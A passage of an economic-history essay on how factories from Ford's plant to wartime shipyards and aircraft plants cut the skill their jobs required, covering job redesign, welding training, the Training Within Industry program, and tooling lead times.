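The percentages are shares of jobs, not of workers. One kind of job might employ a single man and another several hundred, so the table does not show that 79% of Ford's workers could learn their work within a week. The last row includes toolmaking and die sinking. Ford denied that the company had taken skill out of work and said it had put "a higher skill into planning, management, and tool building". Workers counted as proficient before they reached full speed. According to the book, a man could reach an acceptable rate in two or three days but would do more after a year.

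The company's labor records support Ford's claim that the work was easy, though Ford had every reason to make it sound that way. The company hired 50,448 men in 1913 to maintain an average workforce of 13,623, an annual turnover of 370%. About a tenth of the workforce was absent on an average day, so 1,300 or 1,400 replacements were doing tasks new to them. A factory that depended on craft skill could hardly have raised its output under those conditions.

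In January 1914 Ford introduced a minimum of five dollars a day for workers who met certain conditions, which doubled most workers' pay. New hires fell to 6,508 in 1915. The Henry Ford's *Ford's Five-Dollar Day*, a museum account, says that training replacements had been expensive. Raff and Summers doubt that turnover cost so much, because the jobs were so simple, and the training table supports them. In either case, Ford raised wages even though its workers were easy to train. A firm that uses the lowest local wage to estimate the savings from redesign may find that people will not put up with the work for that wage.

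### The 1899 survey of hand and machine work

Ford was an extreme case. The best broad evidence comes from a survey that Congress ordered in 1894 and Carroll Wright, the US Commissioner of Labor, published in 1899. Wright's agents visited factories with the most modern methods and listed every operation in making a precisely defined product, such as a dozen 14-tooth steel garden rakes. They recorded who did each operation, with which tools and for how long. Then they looked for people who made the same thing by hand and matched the two sets of operations. For about three-quarters of the products, they had to rely on older records or on people who had once done the work, in one case as far back as 1813.

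Wright's staff could not summarize so much data. More than a century later, the economic historians Atack, Margo and Rhode digitized it and analyzed about 4,400 matched operations from some 550 manufactured products. In *Mechanization Takes Command?* (2022), they found that an operation took on average 17% as much labor time in the factory as by hand. Steam or water power explained between a quarter and a third of the difference, since about 45% of the factory operations used neither.

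Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024), in *De-skilling*, sorted 1,703 occupations into four classes to measure skill. Averaged across operations, skilled manual workers did 43% of the work in hand production and 12% in the factories. Semi-skilled operatives' share rose from 51% to 83%. By their definition, 36% of operations were de-skilled, meaning that less skilled workers did a larger share of the work in the factory.

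Owners decided where to install powered machines, so a simple comparison might confuse the effect of power with their reasons for using it. One of the researchers, an expert on the history of technology, therefore sorted the verbs in the descriptions of the hand operations into those that nineteenth-century engineers could have mechanized, such as "cutting" and "stitching", and those they could not, such as "marking" and "overseeing". The expert did this without looking at the survey. The researchers used this division to predict where factories used power, and estimated that power raised the chance of de-skilling by about ten percentage points. Because 55% of the factory operations used power, that accounts for 5.6 of the 36 points, or about 16% of the de-skilling.

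The division of labor explained much more of the de-skilling than power did. The average worker did 49% of the operations for a product in hand production but only 9% in the factory. In a wider analysis, this difference accounted for about 45% of the de-skilling, while power's share fell to 8%. Atack and colleagues do not claim that the 45% is a causal effect, because they had no equivalent of the verb test for the division of labor.

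Some of the effect may also come from how the researchers measured skill. When a shoemaker made a whole shoe alone, the researchers counted every step as skilled work, including easy ones such as cutting out a lining. If a factory gave the lining to an operative, they counted that step as de-skilled even if it had never needed a shoemaker. Reassigning easy steps this way follows Babbage's principle of buying only the skill each step needs, and it does not show that a novice could do the hard steps.

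The matched operations also leave out most of the new work that factories created. In the 2022 paper, 3,275 operations existed only in the factories, compared with 329 only in hand production. Many of the new operations involved supplying power, inspecting or overseeing, and some of these probably needed considerable skill.

### Did industry as a whole lose skill?

Harry Braverman, who had worked as a coppersmith, gave the best-known answer in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers under capitalism collect the knowledge of craftsmen, move the planning into an office and use their control of that knowledge to dictate each step. His clearest example was Taylor's instruction cards. He expected the process to spread to one kind of work after another because it gives employers cheaper workers and more control over them.

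The 1899 survey supports the part of this argument about craftsmen in nineteenth-century factories, but it doesn't reveal the managers' motives. Ford writes in his book that the company first tried to hire machinists and could not find enough of them. That shortage would have been a reason to simplify the work even without any wish for control. But Raff and Summers note that single-purpose machines and the assembly line also let the company set the pace of work.

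Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found that the pattern changed early in the twentieth century. In *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity* (1998), they found that American industries with more capital per worker and more purchased electricity between 1909 and 1929 paid their manual workers more. The same industries employed better-educated manual workers in 1940. They argue that early factories needed many people to feed machines and carry materials, while electric motors and continuous processes removed many of these jobs and left more work running and maintaining equipment. Simplified jobs could therefore be a step towards automation, after which the average skill of the remaining workers rose.

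Goldin and Katz's results count against the claim that new technology always lowers the demand for skill, but they do not refute Braverman's account of what happened to particular crafts. Goldin and Katz measured schooling and wages across industries, and a high-school graduate is not necessarily better at a trade than a machinist who left school at 14. Katz and Margo (2014), in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, found that manufacturing "hollowed out" in the nineteenth century. The share of artisans fell while the shares of white-collar workers and of operatives and laborers both grew. In the economy as a whole, the share of low-skill jobs fell.

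Braverman objected in particular to the "semi-skilled" label that Alba Edwards, a Census Bureau statistician, gave to factory operatives, many of whom had only brief training. The label made the workforce look more skilled even though workers had learned nothing new. Atack and colleagues based their classes on Edwards's system, so on Braverman's view their operatives had even less skill than the label suggests.

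Atack and colleagues define mechanization as the use of steam or water power, so a hand-operated drill with a good jig counts as unmechanized. Some of the effect they attribute to divided work may therefore come from jigs, fixtures and dies. Wright's agents listed the tools used in each operation, however, and a researcher could use those lists to separate guided tools from plain ones. The analysis also has no measure of how foremen taught the operatives, so it cannot show how much instruction the simplified work still needed.

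## Wartime shipyards and aircraft plants: equipment, experience and quality

The Second World War gave American shipyards far more work than experienced shipbuilders could do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (1945) puts the workforce at 168,000 in June 1940 and 1,723,000 in December 1943, so at least nine in ten of the December 1943 workers had not been working in the yards in June 1940.

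The best-known product of these yards was the Liberty ship, a cargo vessel that the US Maritime Commission ordered in one standard design. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, counts 2,580 deliveries from 16 yards over four years, by far the largest production run of a single ship design.

### How the yards made the work easier

The Liberty yards moved much of the work away from the slipway, the berth where a hull is built. Steel entered on the inland side of the yard and went to a large area where crews built major sections of the ship. Rails or cranes carried the sections to the slipway, where large cranes lifted them onto the hull for joining. A yard's output depended mainly on how many slipways it had and how long each hull occupied one, so building sections elsewhere let it launch more ships. Working inland was also easier, because crews could hold a plate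 at a convenient angle and had room for machines.

Workers did most of the joining by welding, which melts the edges of two pieces of metal so that they fuse. A Liberty ship had almost 600,000 feet (about 114 miles) of welded joints, and welders did about a third of the direct labor. Lewis (1945), in *Employment Opportunities for Welders*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin, notes that welding did away with the overlapping plates and the holes that riveting required. It also meant that the yards needed a very large number of people in a single trade. They employed about 9,000 welders and flame-cutters in March 1940 and 180,000 in December 1943.

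An arc welder guides a metal rod along the joint by hand, holding it a short distance away. That distance and the rod's speed largely determine the quality of the weld. The easiest position is "downhand", with the joint lying flat below the welder. Large machines called positioners turned the work so that every joint could be welded downhand, which cut the time for some welds by as much as half. Automatic machines moved the arc themselves and were most useful on long, straight seams between plates. At one company building cargo ships, these machines laid seven feet of certain welds in the time a hand welder took to lay one.

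Large orders also let producers divide welding into narrower jobs. Lewis reports that some of these jobs consisted of very repetitive operations that people could learn fairly quickly. The yards therefore used most of the methods of redesigning work at once, and no record shows how much each contributed.

### What a short welding course could teach

Lewis considered about 200 hours of instruction enough for competent production work. An all-round welder also needed experience, and had to be able to read blueprints, plan a job, set it up in jigs or other holding devices, and use every welding technique expertly. The American Welding Society's code for a basic course called for at least 150 hours of actual welding and 20 hours of theory.

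Wartime courses were usually shorter, at about 120 or 130 hours. After 30 hours, a trainee could begin on simple jobs such as tack welding, making short welds that hold parts together until someone completes the joint. About 1.5 million people received some welding instruction between July 1940 and December 1944, roughly four times the peak number of welders and flame-cutters in all industries. Lewis attributes the difference mainly to turnover and to trainees who never took a welding job or soon left one.

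Instruction continued after the course. At its peak, shipbuilding had at least 15,000 to 20,000 welding supervisors, about one for every seven to nine welders. A national job instruction program taught supervisors in war industries how to train newcomers. The yards had found a way to use people with little skill without turning most of them into craftsmen. Lewis expected many wartime welders to have trouble finding similar work in peacetime, because their experience was too specialized to transfer easily. All-round welders had better prospects.

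In *Shipyard Diary of a Woman Welder* (1944), Augusta Clawson describes going to work on an oil tanker after eight days of training. At school she had sat at a bench and welded flat and vertical plates, using both hands. On her first day aboard, she worked in a room about four feet by ten with four other people. She lay on the floor to weld, made overhead welds for the first time, and bent her rod to reach behind hinges set close to a wall. Some of her welds were good and some were "frightful", but they held up a solid steel door.

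Clawson wanted the school to teach welding in more positions, including with one hand, because welders on the ship sometimes had to cling to a ladder with the other. She also found that setting her machine to the wrong heat caused her more difficulty that day than the welding itself. This was one trainee's first day aboard, and she was bracing a door, which was less critical than joining the hull. Still, her account shows a limit of redesign. Positioners could turn sections of a ship only before assembly, so some welders still had to work overhead and in cramped spaces. For those jobs, the yards depended on training and practice.

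### Why each ship took less labor

Output per worker in the Liberty program rose by an average of 40% a year for three years. The table gives Thompson's figures for the four largest yards, with labor in thousands of hours.

| Yard | Labor: first ship | Labor: record | Labor: last ship | Days: first ship | Days: record | Days: last ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 1,735 | 406 | 475 | 273 | 31 | 48 |
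| Richmond No. 2, California | 1,164 | 302 | 352 | 159 | 25 | 27 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 1,199 | 412 | 465 | 244 | 28 | 40 |
| Oregon | 1,058 | 294 | 530 | 253 | 20 | 25 |

The Richmond record excludes a ship the yard finished in seven days as a publicity stunt. At all four yards, the last Liberty ship took more labor than its record ship, and at Oregon it took 80% more. Experience alone would not produce that pattern. But the yards were also switching to other types of ship by then, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics warned that such changes interrupted the savings.

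The economist Leonard Rapping gave the standard explanation in 1965, which was that the yards learned by building ships. He estimated an equation of this form from the records of 15 yards:

monthly output = A × e^(λt) × W^α × L^β × E^γ

Here W is the number of slipways in use, L is hours of labor, and E, the measure of experience, is the number of tons the yard had already delivered. The term with t allows for a steady trend over time, and A is a constant. The regression finds the exponents that best fit the records, and γ estimates how output rose with experience if slipways and labor stayed the same. Rapping's estimates of γ averaged 0.23. Doubling E multiplies output by 2^γ, so a yard that doubled its experience produced about 17% more per month. A yard doubles its experience four times between its 20th ship and its 320th, which would multiply its output by about 1.9 at that rate. Rapping's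 individual estimates ranged from 11% to 34% per doubling.

The equation's weak point is that it measures equipment by W, the number of slipways at a yard, which hardly changed. A yard with a few cranes in 1941 and many in 1943 therefore counts as having the same equipment in both years. If the new cranes raised output, the gain would appear in the regression as the effect of something else that was rising at the time, most likely experience.

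Thompson (2001), in the published version of the 1997 paper, added new records of capital investment and found that the estimated rate of learning depended on whether the regression included them. Rapping's 17% estimate may therefore include some of the effect of new equipment.

### Calship's investment

The California Shipbuilding Corporation (Calship) shows why the effects of experience and equipment are hard to separate. It began building its yard in January 1941 and laid the first keel that May, while much of the yard was still unfinished. The cost of a ship fell from $3.8 million for the first to $2.7 million for the last, which was delivered in May 1944.

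The Maritime Commission approved $9.1 million for Calship's original yard, about a third of what it eventually authorized. In January 1942, after Calship had laid 19 keels, the Commission approved another $2.8 million for prefabrication buildings and welding equipment. In June, with 50 keels laid, it approved $1.9 million for bigger cranes and more welding equipment. It authorized a further $8.2 million in smaller amounts between May 1941 and January 1943, and then $4.7 million to help convert the yard to build larger ships.

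Thompson points out that the major purchases followed unexpected orders, which counts against the argument that experience caused this investment by showing managers which equipment they lacked. The January approval came on the day Calship won a contract for 109 more ships, and the June approval on the day it won one for another 60. The argument from experience has some support in the testimony of Admiral Vickery, the Commission's vice-chairman, who told Congress that yards kept thinking of new things they wanted, like a child with candy.

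Those orders also made the equipment cheap per ship. Spread over 109 ships, $2.8 million is about $25,700 each, or less than 1% of the cost of the last Liberty ship. At $1.20 an hour, the average for first-class welders on the Pacific coast, the equipment had to save about 21,400 hours per ship to pay for itself, or roughly 2% of the labor a ship took at the time.

Comparisons between yards also suggest that equipment affected productivity. Four yards with above-average productivity averaged 41 tons of crane capacity per slipway, compared with 27 tons at three less productive yards. They also had 60% more prefabrication space per slipway. But spending on machinery alone does not explain the difference, since Bethlehem-Fairfield, one of the less productive yards, had spent more per slipway than any of the others.

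Much of the early improvement came from finishing the yards. Vickery told Congress in 1942 that it took "about a year to put a yard in and get really producing". In January 1942, a yard at South Portland, Maine, had four ships under construction but only three of its seven planned cranes working, and workers were welding two of the ships largely by hand. Calship's 20th ship took 157 days, but its 21st, begun about two weeks later, took 119, which suggests that the prefabrication shops had only just become fully available.

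In the 1997 draft, Thompson used only Calship's records and left almost no role for experience. He attributed a 45% fall in labor per ship over the first 20 ships to the yard having been unfinished when production began. After that, new capital explained most of the improvement, and on average only about 5% of the reduction in labor was unexplained.

Thompson's draft is weak evidence that experience hardly mattered, because two choices in the analysis favored that result. First, Thompson attributed the entire gain on the first 20 ships to the unfinished yard, although new workers and managers would probably have learned fastest then. Second, Thompson had to estimate how much capital was in use, and corrected for errors in that estimate by predicting capital from the date and the yard's cumulative output. Cumulative output is the usual measure of experience, so if experience saved labor directly,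 this method would have credited some of the saving to capital.

Cumulative output also measures the experience of a whole yard, not how much individual workers learned. That experience includes managers finding a better order of work or a better place for the steel, so some of the regression's estimated effect of experience may come from inexpensive redesign. Shipyard employment fell by 268,000 during 1944, yet the yards delivered slightly more merchant ships than in 1943 and about 30% more naval tonnage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics credited the experience of building the same types repeatedly, but repeated orders also made special equipment worth buying.

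### Speed and cracked hulls

On 16 January 1943, the new tanker *Schenectady* split in two at its dock in Oregon, in calm water, with a noise people heard at least a mile away. Several other ships had already cracked without attracting much notice. Thompson's draft lists 103 Liberty ships with at least one fracture that endangered or sank the ship, and another 291 with fractures that could have become that serious.

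The people in charge had knowingly accepted some of this risk. In early 1942, the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, told shipyards that finishing serviceable ships early mattered more than "the high measure of perfection required for full durability".

At Calship, 63 of the 306 standard Liberty ships fractured. Thompson compared them with the others, allowing for how long each ship served, when the yard began it, and whether it had the design changes that officials required in spring 1943. Ships built with less labor were more likely to crack. For the older design, the predicted chance of a fracture rose from about zero at 1.25 million hours of direct labor to almost a third at 350,000 hours. Ships built with less labor also contained more prefabricated and machine-welded joints, so the comparison does not prove that hurried workers caused the cracks.

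There is good evidence of bad workmanship, though. The Coast Guard blamed the *Schenectady* failure on defective welds in critical seams. Charles Wilson of the War Production Board visited most of the yards afterwards and found poor supervision and fraud. Some welders laid loose electrodes or pieces of iron in a joint and covered them with a thin weld. This practice, called slugging, was much faster and earned them bonuses for quick work. At Calship, some unskilled welders had skilled friends or relatives take their qualifying tests. Better teaching would not have stopped people from cheating, and a finished weld is hard to inspect. The spread of automatic welding in late 1942 also weakened some critical joints.

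Design also affected the risk of fracture. For a ship built with 350,000 hours of direct labor, the predicted chance of a fracture fell from a third to about a tenth after the design changes of 1943. Some of that improvement may have come from closer supervision, which would have begun around the same time. Later research, notably by the metallurgist Constance Tipper at Cambridge, showed that the steel became brittle in the cold. Welding then let a crack run from one plate to the next. When the ore ship *Belle Isle* split across its deck in February 1943, riveted seams in its sides kept it from breaking apart.

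A poor weld could start a crack, the shape of the hull could concentrate the stress there, and brittle steel could let it spread. Investigators never agreed on how much each contributed, so the number of fractures doesn't measure how badly novices welded. Thompson estimated that the expected cost of fractures, in repairs and lost service, never exceeded 3% of the labor in Calship's first ship. By that estimate, which excludes the value of sailors' lives, lower quality accounts for only a small part of the productivity gain.

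### Aircraft plants under pressure

Aircraft factories also had to change how they worked. Before the war, they built planes to order, largely by hand. A Ford executive who visited the Consolidated plant in San Diego compared its methods to a tailor fitting a suit. During the war, factories divided the plane into interchangeable parts and arranged the work along production lines, as Ford did at its Willow Run bomber plant. Between January 1942 and the peak, monthly aircraft production grew about 3.5-fold, while labor hours and factory floor space each grew nearly 2.5-fold.

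*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) used monthly records from 61 plants to investigate what caused the improvement. An ordinary learning curve can mislead because the government gave more orders to plants that it expected to deliver. Plants that built up more experience had already been more productive the year before. Ilzetzki therefore predicted the demand on each production line from the output of the same broad type of aircraft on all other lines. The military wanted more bombers or fewer trainers because of events in the war, so these shifts in demand did not depend on how efficient a particular plant had become.

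A 1% rise in demand increased a line's output per hour of labor by about a third of a percent within a year. Allowing for floor space and investment in equipment hardly changed the result, which suggests extra capital was less important here than in Thompson's shipyards. Plants that had already been using their buildings for more hours of the day had gains in output per hour about 60% larger than other plants, and gains after allowing for capital twice as large. The version published in 2024 also concludes that demand raised productivity mainly where it strained capacity.

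Ilzetzki does not rule out learning from experience, since current and past output rose together and are difficult to separate. But a plant near its limit had a stronger reason to change its methods than a plant with idle capacity, which could meet a new order by adding a shift. Ilzetzki's team searched newspapers and company reports for mentions of mass production to trace those changes. By the end of the war, nearly half the plants had reported new methods, and almost all of these had started the war with high use of their capacity. Press mentions are a rough measure, and the busy plants may have differed in other ways.

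The military made line production easier by agreeing to buy standard models. Workers at separate modification centers then adapted the finished planes to the needs of the army or navy. This kept many small changes out of the main factory, where they would have disrupted the line.

Plants also sent more work to small feeder shops in nearby towns, which assembled parts such as wingtips. At the median plant, the share of labor done in feeder shops rose from 10% to 30%. An official history of the Army Air Forces, which Ilzetzki quotes, says the system allowed the use of unskilled labor. Another contemporary account explains how: "Tooling made the pieces fit, no matter where they originated." But many executives told researchers after the war that subcontracting had been more trouble than it was worth. Frequent design changes made the feeder shops hard to supervise, and the main plants had to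 inspect their work repeatedly and reject much of it.

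## Wartime job instruction: what better training achieved

From August 1940 to September 1945, the US government ran Training Within Industry (TWI), a national program that taught supervisors in shipyards and factories how to train newcomers. It is the strongest historical case for instruction because it reached thousands of plants at low cost and its main course covered teaching rather than machinery.

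According to Huntzinger's *The Roots of Lean*, the staff of the Training Within Industry (TWI) Service first tried to advise plants one by one, but requests for help with machinery, materials and labor disputes soon overwhelmed them. They decided to concentrate on supervisors instead, because plants short of experienced people had promoted many who were not ready for the job. TWI's 1943 bulletin, *The Training Within Industry Program*, lists three ten-hour courses for supervisors. Job Instruction taught them how to break in new workers, Job Relations how to promote teamwork, and Job Methods, the course in redesign, how to simplify and improve the way a job was done.

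### The four-step lesson

Job Instruction taught every supervisor the same lesson plan. It came from Charles Allen, a vocational instructor who had trained shipyard workers in the First World War, when the yards needed ten times as many people and could find only beginners. The four steps were:

1. Prepare the worker: put the newcomer at ease and find out what he or she already knows.
2. Present the job: show and explain it one step at a time.
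3. Try it out: have the worker do the job, and correct errors as they happen.
4. Follow up: let the worker carry on alone, but come back to check.

Before the lesson, the supervisor wrote a breakdown of the job. One column listed the steps that moved the work forward. The other listed key points, meaning anything that could spoil the job, injure the worker or make the work easier. The Job Instruction manual demonstrated this with the fire underwriters' knot, which electricians tied in a lamp cord so that a tug would not pull the wires off their terminals. In outline, the breakdown was:

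| Step | Key points |
|---|---|
| Untwist and straighten the cord | Six inches |
| Make the right loop | In front of the main strand |
| Make the left loop | Toward you, under the stub, behind the main strand |
| Put the end through the loop | |
| Pull tight | Ends even, knot snug |

The trainer first described the knot to a volunteer in words alone, then demonstrated it without explaining, to show that neither method worked well. The trainer then taught it in four steps. The key points are an attempt to write down some of an experienced worker's tacit knowledge. They include which way the wire goes, but the learner still has to pull the wire to find out how tight "snug" is, so the third step matters as much as the second.

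Supervisors took the course in groups of at most ten, over five two-hour meetings, and practiced on jobs from their own plants. Their instructors had taken a course of only fifty hours.

### Lens grinding

TWI's most famous success came before it had standard courses. In the summer of 1940, arms production needed 350 more lens grinders, and the trade took five years or more to master. *How to Quickly Multiply Skilled Workers*, a consultant's blog post, says TWI's staff studied the work and found that it consisted of twenty operations. The program's final report, which AllAboutLean summarizes, says training time fell from sixty months to less than four. Some later accounts say it was under six weeks by 1945.

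These figures probably compare two different jobs. A grinder with five years' training knew the whole trade, while a newcomer could start work after learning a small part of it. If the twenty operations had all taken equally long to learn, each would have taken three of the original sixty months. Splitting the trade could then explain the entire fall to just under four months, even if the teaching had not improved. Better teaching, or something else, would still have to explain a further fall to six weeks, which is half of the three months.

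That is only a rough check, because some operations must have been harder than others and apprentices also spend much of their time on ordinary production. The companies and their equipment stayed much the same, as admirers of the program point out, but this does not show that teaching made the difference, because an employer can divide a trade without buying equipment.

### An engine plant that split the jobs first

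In another case TWI described, the Wright Corporation was opening a factory at Lockland, Ohio, in 1941 to make 1,000 aircraft engines a month with about 10,000 workers. Most machining operations had to be accurate to two ten-thousandths of an inch. The Office of Production Management's *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant* says that Wright could not find enough craftsmen, so it had to break skilled jobs into production operations and train unskilled people to do them.

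Trainee machine operators spent one week on blueprints, shop mathematics and measuring instruments, and three weeks learning to run one machine. They practiced on rejected engine parts, following a sheet that listed the operations in order. After that, they spent six to eight weeks on the production line beside an experienced operator. The course took ten to twelve weeks, far less than an apprenticeship, but it prepared them for one machine or operation rather than a trade.

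Wright also selected its beginners with tests of intelligence, temperament and mechanical ability, and its own training school required them to have finished high school or vocational school. Many of the school's trainees had worked in machine shops about ten years earlier. The company brought more than 200 supervisors and other key people from its existing plants, and it kept an apprenticeship system. Operators could earn more by learning to set up their own machines, which suggests that others set them up at first. The bulletin appeared while the plant was starting production, so most of its figures are plans, and it is not evidence of how well the trainees worked.

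In its 1943 bulletin, TWI advised plants to develop "production specialists" through intensive instruction in basic operations. It never claimed that this would turn beginners into craftsmen, and it advised plants to train a limited number of all-round mechanics separately, through apprenticeships, to fill the remaining skilled jobs.

### The program's own results

By the time it closed, TWI had issued 1,005,170 certificates for Job Instruction, 490,022 for Job Relations and 244,773 for Job Methods. With two smaller courses, the total was 1,750,650, in 16,511 plants and unions. This total counts a supervisor who took two courses twice, although writers often give it as the number of people trained.

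TWI also asked plants about their results seven times between May 1943 and September 1945. Huntzinger reproduces the share of plants that reported an improvement of at least 25%:

| Result | May 1943 | Feb. 1944 | Nov. 1944 | Apr. 1945 | Sept. 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More production | 37% | 62% | 76% | 64% | 86% |
| Less training time | 48% | 79% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Less labor | 11% | 47% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
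| Less scrap | 11% | 53% | 20% | 61% | 55% |

These figures are weak evidence that the courses worked. TWI could enter a plant only if its management cooperated, so the figures come from plants whose managers already expected some benefit. Each firm chose a representative to report back to TWI, and that person had an interest in reporting success. Many instructors were employees of the firms where they taught.

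There was no comparison group either. War plants were gaining experience and equipment anyway, so many could have raised production by 25% without TWI. The table also combines the effects of all the courses, so some of the labor savings may have come from Job Methods. One warehouse cut the labor of wrapping large rolls of cloth by 48% by redesigning the method.

The scrap figures are the least impressive, and they relate most directly to whether beginners were doing good work. The share of plants reporting a large reduction in scrap fell from 53% to 20% within nine months, then tripled within the next five. Swings that large suggest different plants answered each time, or that few answered.

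### A comparison with firms that missed out

Bianchi and Giorcelli (2021), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, tried to supply the missing comparison group. Their results look strong, but a journal has since retracted a related study by one of them, which affects how far readers can rely on this one.

They identified 25,393 firms with war contracts, of which 11,575 applied to TWI. Only 6,056 of the applicants received any training, mainly because TWI, whose staff never exceeded 415, had too few instructors. Each instructor could teach only one course, usually as a short-term volunteer in one of 364 local areas. A firm that applied where most instructors taught Job Instruction was therefore more likely to get that course first, whatever the firm needed.

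The study uses difference-in-differences, which here means comparing the change at trained firms with the change at firms that applied but were not trained. If sales rise from 100 to 130 at trained firms and from 100 to 120 at untrained applicants, the estimated effect is 10, because sales at the trained firms would probably have risen by 20 anyway. This works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without training. Bianchi and Giorcelli found no difference in their trends during the five years before training, and the firms' earlier characteristics did not predict which of them TWI trained.

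| Outcome | Within a year of training | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 5.3% higher | 21.7% higher in year eight, 16% in year ten |
| Productivity | 6% higher | 27% higher in year ten |

Productivity here means total factor productivity, or output relative to all the labor, capital and materials a firm uses. The estimates cover firms that took one ten-hour course or none. In the study, 90% of trained firms survived for ten years, compared with 64% of untrained applicants.

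If the estimates are right, the training was a bargain. Its direct cost was about $88 per trained supervisor in 2020 dollars, and ten hours of lessons would add $450 at the $45 an hour that Bianchi and Giorcelli assume for a supervisor's time. Unlike a jig, the lesson plan could also be used for every product a plant made.

### Which course made the difference

All three courses raised sales and productivity, but Job Relations had the largest effect on every measure of performance. Job Instruction was the only course that did not raise the return on assets, a measure of profitability.

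| Course | Changes in the firms' financial reports |
|---|---|
| Job Instruction | More spending on regular maintenance, less on machine repairs and injuries |
| Job Relations | More likely to pay performance bonuses and fund on-the-job training, fewer strikes |
| Job Methods | Smaller inventories, more new product lines and marketing |

According to Bianchi and Giorcelli, firms that took the Job Instruction course introduced standard procedures, better lighting, tidier floors and regular maintenance. Some of these changed the workplace, so the course's effect combines better instruction with some inexpensive redesign. The results for firms that took several courses are even harder to interpret.

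The study also measures firms' performance rather than how quickly their beginners learned. A well-run company can sell more without lowering the skill its jobs require. The data may allow a more direct test, because firms that lost workers to the draft had to tell the government how long each replacement would need to become fully productive. Bianchi and Giorcelli used these records to describe the workforce and trace suppliers. Comparing the estimates from before and after Job Instruction would come closer to showing the effect of the teaching, although firms had a reason to exaggerate them when they wanted to keep a worker out of the army.

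### How far to trust the study

On 1 December 2026, the *American Economic Review* retracted an earlier article that Giorcelli wrote alone, *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2019), about American training for Italian managers in the 1950s. Cantoni (2026), in a comment on the article, reported that the archival records on the participating firms could not be located. According to Crosnoe (2026), in *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor's article, citing evidence authenticity issues*, a specialist working for the journal examined ten document images that Giorcelli had supplied and found text from the digital era in nine of them. Giorcelli contests the retraction.

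The retraction concerns different firms, different archives and an article that Bianchi did not write. It does not show a problem with the TWI data. But the TWI study also depends on historical records that its authors collected and matched, and it cites the Italian results as a sign that effects of this size are plausible. Those results can no longer support that claim, although the study also cites similar effects from an experiment with Indian textile firms.

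In an earlier comment on *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main findings and got similar results with other samples and statistical methods. This does not resolve the question, because they used the data that Bianchi and Giorcelli provided and so tested the calculations but not the records behind them.

The plant count implied by the 2021 version also needs explaining. Applicant firms had six plants on average, and trained firms were similar to the rest, which implies roughly 36,000 plants at the 6,056 trained firms. TWI counted only 16,511 plants and unions in the whole program. Perhaps many firms took the courses at only some of their plants, but the study describes instructors teaching in each plant. Bianchi and Giorcelli cite TWI's monthly records in the US National Archives, so other researchers could check a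 sample of firms against the originals.

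## How long tooling takes, and what 3D printing shortens

A supervisor could finish the wartime Job Instruction course in five two-hour meetings and use it at once, but a plant that redesigned its work had to wait for new tools first. The reasons for that wait matter to forecasts about AI, which could shorten the time spent designing and planning tools more easily than the time spent on metalwork or waiting in a queue.

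### From order to working tool

Most tooling projects go through six steps:

| Step | What happens | Main use of time |
|---|---|---|
| Process planning | Engineers choose the order of operations and decide which ones need a tool | Thinking |
| Tool design | A designer works out the tool's shape, stops and clamps, and may simulate how metal or plastic will flow | Thinking |
| Waiting | The job waits for a purchase order, for steel, and for a free toolmaker or machine | Queueing |
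| Machining | The shop cuts, hardens, grinds and fits the tool | Physical work |
| Tryout | Operators make the first parts and inspectors measure them | Physical work |
| Correction | Engineers find out why parts are wrong, and toolmakers recut the tool | Both thinking and physical work |

The last two steps often repeat. Plastic shrinks as it cools, and sheet metal springs back after a press bends it, so the tool has to differ slightly from the part. Toolmakers seldom get the difference exactly right the first time.

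Suppose a mold takes 12 weeks: three for planning and design, three for waiting, four for machining, and two for tryout and correction. If AI did the planning and design instantly, the mold would still take nine weeks. If people did the design but a printer made the mold in two days with no wait, it would take a little over five weeks. With both changes, it would take just over two weeks, nearly all of it tryout and correction. Better thinking can also shorten those steps, for example when a simulation reveals a flaw before anyone cuts steel.

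Customers cause some of the delay. MoldMaking Technology's *The True Cost Tooling Project Delays* lists late engineering changes, parts that are hard or impossible to make as drawn, missing purchase orders and poor communication as familiar problems. It reports that 66% of the automotive tool shops surveyed had more than half of their recent projects slip by at least two weeks. Almost 15% of the industry's business was on hold, the equivalent of 80 idle shops. Design software could catch a part that no mold can make, but a missing purchase order needs a decision from the customer.

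### Ordinary lead times and a five-day die

American mold makers took an average of 12 to 27 weeks to deliver a mold in 1994 and five to nine weeks in 2005, according to surveys by the accounting firm Plante & Moran summarized in MoldMaking Technology's *New Business Model Required For Mold Manufacturers*. The midpoint fell from 19.5 weeks to seven, or about 9% a year.

Better machines and software probably explain part of the improvement, but spare capacity may also have contributed. The 2005 survey found that shops were using their machines little and looking farther away for customers, and a shop with idle machines can start a new job sooner. The same shop could become slower in a boom, even with the same equipment. Overseas competition was already holding down American prices, but the article gives no delivery times for foreign toolmakers, so it does not show whether they were faster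 as well as cheaper.

Lead times also depend on how urgently people treat the job. In 2020, Twin City Die Castings in Minnesota needed a die to cast aluminum pistons for ventilators. Such a die typically takes 12 weeks, according to Modern Machine Shop. Twin City asked for it in five weeks, and the magazine reports that Die-Tech & Engineering, a Michigan toolmaker, delivered it in five days.

Michigan Public (2020) reports that the two companies called in all their engineers and ran their shops around the clock through a weekend. Some engineers designed the die while others ran simulations to find the best speed for pouring the metal. A van took the die to Minneapolis, and Twin City cast its first piston parts early on Thursday morning.

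The companies cut the time much more than the labor. By Michigan Public's account, they packed months of labor into a few days. Thirty people working 12 hours a day for five days, for example, would put in 1,800 hours, about what one person works in a year. Most of the time saved must therefore have come from removing waits, working nights and doing several steps at once. It also helped that Die-Tech had already developed a method for building dies quickly. A shop cannot treat every order this way, because its other customers have to wait in the meantime.

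A 2026 quotation could differ considerably from the 2005 range or the typical 12 weeks of 2020, depending on the size of the part, the accuracy it needs and the toolmaker's order book.

### Willow Run, 1941 to 1944

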